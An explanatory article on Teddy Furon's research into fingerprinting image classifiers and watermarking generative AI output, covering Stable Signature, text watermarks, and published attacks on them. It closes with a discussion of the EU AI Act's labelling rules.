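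The method relies on classifiers' mistakes. Two independently trained models agree on easy images but tend to fail on different hard ones, while a slightly altered copy repeats most of the original's mistakes. Maho and colleagues tested this on 35 well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered these models in ten ways, for example by removing connections, storing the parameters less precisely or compressing the input images. They had 1,081 models in all after excluding versions that lost more than 15% of their accuracy.

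If the black box is certain to be one of these models, the program works by elimination. It picks the photograph that should rule out the most candidates, compares the black box's answer with its records and repeats. The program needed at most three queries to confirm or reject a suspicion, and at most five to identify the model from scratch. Occasionally two versions of the same original gave identical answers to every photograph, so the program could name the original but not the exact version.

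A thief is more likely to use a version that the owner has never seen. The program then sends a random selection of photographs and records whether each model gets them right. From these records it calculates a distance, given here in the form that Furon, in *What is in the black box?*, uses in his slides:

d(A, B) = 1 − I(Y; Z) / H(Y, Z)

Y and Z are the two models' records, I is the information they share, and H is their total information. The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for unrelated ones. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 photographs right. If they are unrelated, they agree on about 50, and the distance is about 1. If they agree on 90, the distance is about 0.64. The photographs should be of medium difficulty, because every model looks like a copy on easy ones, and even a real copy answers almost at random on very hard ones.

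Maho and colleagues set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of unrelated models. With 100 queries and a well-chosen mix of photographs, they detected 91.1% of the altered copies, compared with 66.9% for their implementation of IPGuard. With 200 queries, the figures were 97.4% and 72.7%. Results improved in the 2023 journal version, pages of which appear in Furon's slides. Detection there reaches 95% at about 150 queries and 99.4% at 500.

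Identifying the original among 30 known models is harder, because the program must also detect when the black box comes from none of them. The success rate at 500 queries was 91.8% in the first version and 98.6% in the revised table, although the revised text still describes about 10% of cases as undecided.

A 5% false positive rate is high for an accusation of theft. An owner who checked 100 unrelated services would wrongly suspect about five, whereas the film codes limit each innocent customer's risk of being accused to about one in a billion. The film distributor can calculate that risk because it drew the strings from a known distribution, but the distribution of an independently trained classifier's mistakes is unknown. Furon calls a fingerprint "a piece of evidence … but not a proof". The method also fails on classifiers that are almost never wrong. It identifies only the model, not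 the person who leaked it, since identical copies give identical answers. Tracing the person requires a different mark in each copy, as in Stable Signature, the image-generator watermark that Furon developed with Meta.

For stronger proof of ownership, Furon turned to watermarking the classifier itself. In his 2022 method with Kassem Kallas, the owner trains the model to give strange answers to a few chosen images. A secret key and a digest of each image determine the answer, so anyone who alters an image to fake a match also changes the required answer. In a test with ten classes and 40 images, the model still gave 98% of the secret answers after attempts to remove them. With a randomly chosen key, the probability of so many matches is about 2⁻¹²⁵. On a harder task with 100 classes, the model kept only 16% of 400 answers after an attack. That many matches would still be extremely unlikely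 by chance, and the attack lowered the model's accuracy by 24.5 percentage points.

Fingerprints can also help attackers. In 2023 Maho, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon used them to find which of a set of public models was most similar to a black-box model. Adversarial examples that an attacker develops on that public model are then more likely to fool the black-box model too.

A developer can imitate a language model without stealing its parameters by training another model on the text it writes. "Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" reports that a watermark in that text leaves a faint trace in the new model. Running the usual extractor on the new model's output is not enough to detect it, so the researchers designed more sensitive tests. When only 5% of the training text was watermarked, their test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵, meaning that a trace this strong would appear by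 chance about once in 100,000 cases. That result is for an open model, whose parameters the investigator can inspect. Detection is much weaker when the investigator can only query the model.

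## Watermarking generative AI with Meta FAIR

Furon's work with Meta grew out of the doctorate that Pierre Fernandez began in 2021. Furon advised him together with Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze of FAIR. In his CV, Fernandez says he started Meta's watermarking research as part of this doctorate, which he defended in January 2025. His thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), describes how research on watermarks grew with the DVD, slowed in the 2010s and revived when image generators and language models became popular.

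Their first joint method, from 2022, used a neural network trained on images without human labels. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space of many dimensions. The secret key is another direction in that space. To embed the watermark, a program gradually adjusts the pixels until the image's direction is close enough to the key. The marked images therefore lie in a cone around the key, much as in Broken Arrows, but the space now comes from a neural network. The method was slow, at about half a second per image, and weak against cropping. In a later comparison, it recovered every bit from unedited images but only 73% of them after a crop that kept a tenth of the image, when guessing would get 50%.

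### How Stable Signature works

The next method was for image generators that anyone can download. According to Meta's 2023 announcement of the method, *Stable Signature*, people had created more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. The open-source release of Stable Diffusion, a well-known generator, added a watermark after generating each image, so users could remove it by deleting one line of code. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues built the watermark into the generator itself.

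Their method applies to latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed representation of an image and then use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. It changes only the decoder, in two stages:

1. The researchers train two networks together. One hides a random 48-bit message in an image, and the other, the extractor, reads it back after a random edit such as a crop or JPEG compression. They then discard the first network and keep the extractor.
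2. They choose a fixed 48-bit signature and retrain the decoder until the extractor finds this signature in whatever image the decoder produces.

The second stage minimises a sum of two errors:

L = L_m + λ·L_i

L_m measures how far the extracted bits are from the signature, L_i measures how visibly the image differs from the original decoder's version, and the weight λ balances the two. Retraining takes one minute on a single GPU and uses fewer than 500 images, so a company could give each customer a decoder with a different signature. The watermark remains when customers adapt the generator to their own pictures with common techniques that don't change the decoder.

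The watermark's robustness comes from the first stage. In one experiment, an extractor trained without JPEG compression read only 50% of the bits correctly from heavily compressed images, which is no better than guessing, while an extractor trained with compression read 90%.

### Testing an image

To test an image, the extractor reads 48 bits and a program counts how many match the signature. In an unmarked image, each bit should match with probability one half, like a coin toss. The raw extractor did not behave this way, because its output bits were biased and correlated, so the researchers added a mathematical correction. The probability that an unmarked image reaches a threshold of τ matching bits is then

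FPR(τ) = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed from k = τ to k = 48

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. With a threshold of 41, the false positive rate is about 3 in 10 million. If a company wants to know which customer generated the image, it has to compare the bits with every customer's signature, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. To keep the total risk below one in a million, it must raise the threshold:

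| Signatures compared | Matching bits required | Total false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 of 48 | 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 44 of 48 | 8 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 46 of 48 | 4 in 10 million |

At a false positive rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited images. They detected 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the image, and 65% after a milder crop combined with brightening and JPEG compression. At a false positive rate of one in a million, they detected more than 90% of the cropped images. They measured the detection rates but calculated the false positive rates from the formula, because measuring such rare errors would take too many images. The best passive method they knew of, which looks for traces that generators leave unintentionally, detected half of the generated images and wrongly flagged about one real image in 100. A platform that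 receives a billion real images a day would get about 10 million false alarms a day with that method, and about one with the watermark.

The crops all came from the centre of the image. The researchers say that a crop's position makes little difference but its content matters, and that the extractor cannot read the watermark from a crop of plain blue sky.

Identifying a customer is harder than detecting the watermark. Among 100,000 customers, the program identified the right one for 98% of unedited images but only 40% after the combined edits. Those edits leave an average of 44 of the 48 bits correct (about 92%), below the required 46. The researchers point out that someone who generates three images would still be identified about 80% of the time. This assumes that identification succeeds or fails independently for each image, which may not hold for someone who mostly makes pictures with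 large uniform areas. In these tests, the program never identified the wrong customer.

Images from the watermarked generator have a similarity of about 30 decibels to the original generator's, compared with 43 decibels for Broken Arrows. Lower values mean larger changes, so the difference is much greater here. But users never see the original version, so an image only has to look natural. The decoder learned to put the signal in textured areas and avoid plain backgrounds, a practice among watermarkers that Furon had described in 2006. Watermarking barely changed the generator's score on a standard measure of the realism and variety of its images.

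### Removal, forgery and collusion

The 2023 tests also covered deliberate attacks, including compressing an image with a neural network and then rebuilding it. With most networks, this erased the watermark only when it visibly damaged the image, but the same compression network that the generator used could erase the watermark and keep the quality high. Fernandez and colleagues argued that this attack relies on a strong assumption, because a company does not have to release its original, unmarked decoder. This argument is weak for open-source models, because their experiments used a network that such models already shared. Furon later co-wrote a paper that describes Stable Signature as easily removable in this way.

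An attacker who obtains the extractor can erase the watermark with even less damage, or frame another customer by adding that customer's signature to a real photograph. The researchers therefore wanted to keep the extractor private, which the DVD industry had been unable to do.

A customer can also attack the generator by retraining its decoder without the message error L_m. In the 2023 tests, visible defects appeared before the watermark had weakened much. Later researchers removed the watermark with little loss of quality by retraining the decoder in better ways. Another attack, UnMarker, distorts unusual patterns in an image's frequencies and needs neither the model nor the extractor. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, it worked more than half the time on several systems, including Stable Signature.

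Furon returned to traitor tracing to study collusion. Two customers can average the parameters of their decoders to make a new one. Where their signatures agree, the new decoder's images carry the shared bit, and where they differ, the extracted bit is random. This is the marking assumption from the film codes, and the researchers were surprised that it held without any effort on their part. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on only about 24 bits, and about 12 of the other 24 match by chance, so each colluder matches about 36 bits and escapes identification. The researchers suggested using proper tracing codes, but in Meerwald and Furon's tests, even two colluders among a million users required about 300 bits.

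Meta's announcement was more optimistic than these results. Meta claimed that the watermark would probably survive any transformation of the image. But it acknowledged that the method does not extend to generators without a latent representation, and so may not suit future technology.

The security researcher Neal Krawetz has also questioned the method's accuracy. According to a NeuronFeed summary, he found that Stable Signature, like watermarks from Google and Adobe, performed worse than claimed. The summary gives no error rate for Stable Signature.

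Neural watermarks in general seem to have weak security. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) found them less secure than classic methods, even though BOWS-2 participants had broken Furon and Bas's classic scheme years earlier.

### Watermarks in speech and text

Furon also worked with the Meta group on AudioSeal, which marks cloned speech so that an extractor can locate the generated passages in a recording. He worked with them on Watermark Anything as well, which similarly marks parts of an image so that an extractor can locate them.

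Text is harder to mark than images because a program cannot alter a word slightly, as it can a pixel. One common method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the program uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens more likely. The extractor uses the key to count the green tokens. If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 256 tokens should contain about 64 green ones, and a marked text should contain many more.

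Furon, Fernandez and three co-authors checked the false positive rates of such methods in 2023. Earlier researchers had tried about 500 unmarked texts. Furon's team ran a million tests, using 100,000 Wikipedia extracts and ten keys, and got far more false alarms than the theory predicted. In his slides, Furon illustrates one cause with a human-written article that lists species of the insect genus *Nesothrips*. Every line begins with the same tokens, so a green token in the genus name is counted again on each line. About half the tokens were green instead of the expected quarter. Under the standard test, the probability of this happening by chance was 10⁻²¹. The team replaced the usual bell-curve approximation with an exact calculation and counted repeated sequences only once, which brought the error rates in line with the theory.

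In 2024, Furon, Fernandez, Tom Sander, Alain Durmus and Douze found traces of the same word preferences in models trained on watermarked text. Such a model slightly prefers green tokens after phrases it saw in training. Their p-value of one in 100,000 is good evidence against one suspect model, but screening 100,000 innocent models would produce about one false alarm on average. The test also works only if the developer watermarked the text beforehand and kept the key.

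Favouring green tokens can make the text worse, because the best word may be red. In WaterMax (2024), Eva Giboulot and Furon avoided this by leaving the language model unchanged. The model writes several drafts of each passage, and a program keeps the one that scores highest under the secret key. In a simplified example, any one draft has a 10% chance of scoring in the top tenth of ordinary text, but the best of ten drafts has a 65% chance. In a text of 20 passages, about 13 would then score in the top tenth, compared with two in an unmarked text. The chance of an unmarked text reaching 13 is about four in a billion. The method needs more computing time, since ten drafts mean generating ten times as much text.

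### Guiding the image generator

Furon returned to images with Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*. Stable Signature adds its watermark at the last moment, when the decoder fills in fine detail, and JPEG compression discards much of that detail. The newer method acts earlier, while the generator is still removing noise. At each step, a program works out what the finished image would look like, runs an existing extractor on it and measures the mismatch

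L = 1 − cos(φ(x), u)

where φ(x) is the extractor's output for image x and u is the secret direction. It then nudges the next step so as to reduce L. The watermark ends up in slight changes of colour, tone and shape as well as in the fine detail. The program can also crop, compress or rotate the predicted image before measuring the mismatch, which makes the watermark robust to edits that the extractor never met in training.

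Gesny and colleagues tested the method on three image generators with a false positive rate of one in 10 billion. Across a set of common edits, Stable Signature's extractor detected on average roughly half of the images watermarked with its own embedding method, and 98 or 99% of those watermarked with guidance. The new watermark also survived the compression attack that had erased Stable Signature. It resisted the averaging attack, which derives from the one that threatened DVDs, because the signal changes with the content of each image.

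Guidance requires much more computation. One generator needed 25 steps for an ordinary image and 325 with full guidance. Guiding only the last 15 steps reduced the total to 130, with results at least comparable to adding a watermark afterwards. The method also lacks Stable Signature's original advantage, because it leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and someone who runs an open-source model can switch the guidance off. It therefore suits companies that run the generator on their own servers.

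### Furon's views and the AI Act

In his 2024 talk, Furon distinguished two uses of these watermarks: transparency, which means proving that AI generated some content, and traceability, which means identifying the licensed user who generated it. He borrowed the DVD industry's motto, "keep honest people honest", to describe whom the technology can stop. Watermarks work against ordinary people who use commercial products, but not against organised criminals or hostile states that can train their own generators. Forensic methods also fail against these groups because investigators have too few examples to learn from. Furon put a question mark next to open-source generators, the case for which he had helped design Stable Signature.

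In *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, a position paper from the same year, Fernandez, Level and Furon argue that watermarking is inevitable because it has advantages over other ways to establish where content came from. They consider robustness "not truly problematic" and want researchers and regulators to work on other questions, such as how far to trust a result and how different companies' systems can work together.

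A test of a newer Meta product suggests that they dismissed robustness too quickly. In July 2026, Reuters generated 40 images with Muse Image, whose watermark is called Content Seal, and submitted them to Meta's public detection tool. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their size, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. The crops were milder than those in the Stable Signature tests, but Content Seal is a different watermark, and 40 images are a small sample. In University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026), the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu, who had not examined the tool, says that how well a watermark survives such edits depends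 on its design.

European law now requires much of what Furon discussed. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, companies that provide generators of audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) dates the labelling duty from 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) does not require a notice that people can see, so the EBU's summary that all AI-generated content now needs a label is broader than the article itself.

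The paragraph covers transparency but not traceability, so a provider can comply by using one signature for all its users, without identifying anyone. It also legally requires interoperability, which the position paper had treated as an open question. Fernandez has since advised on the EU's code of practice for labelling AI-generated content.

In his talk, Furon also asked who should run the extractor and whether the public should have access to it. These questions have become more pressing since the law took effect. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, reports that Anthropic announced a watermark for text from its Claude models to comply with Article 50. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reports that by November much of Claude's text carried the watermark, but most people could not test for it.

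AI companies have a reason to restrict access to the extractor, because an attacker who can use it can alter a file and test it repeatedly until the watermark disappears, as with a DVD player at home. Furon warned that billions of items will carry marks made with the same technique, so an attacker who breaks it could pass off generated content as real, or discredit a genuine photograph by adding a watermark. But if only the provider can run the extractor, everyone else has to trust its results. Reuters was able to discover the cropping problem because Meta had made its tool public.
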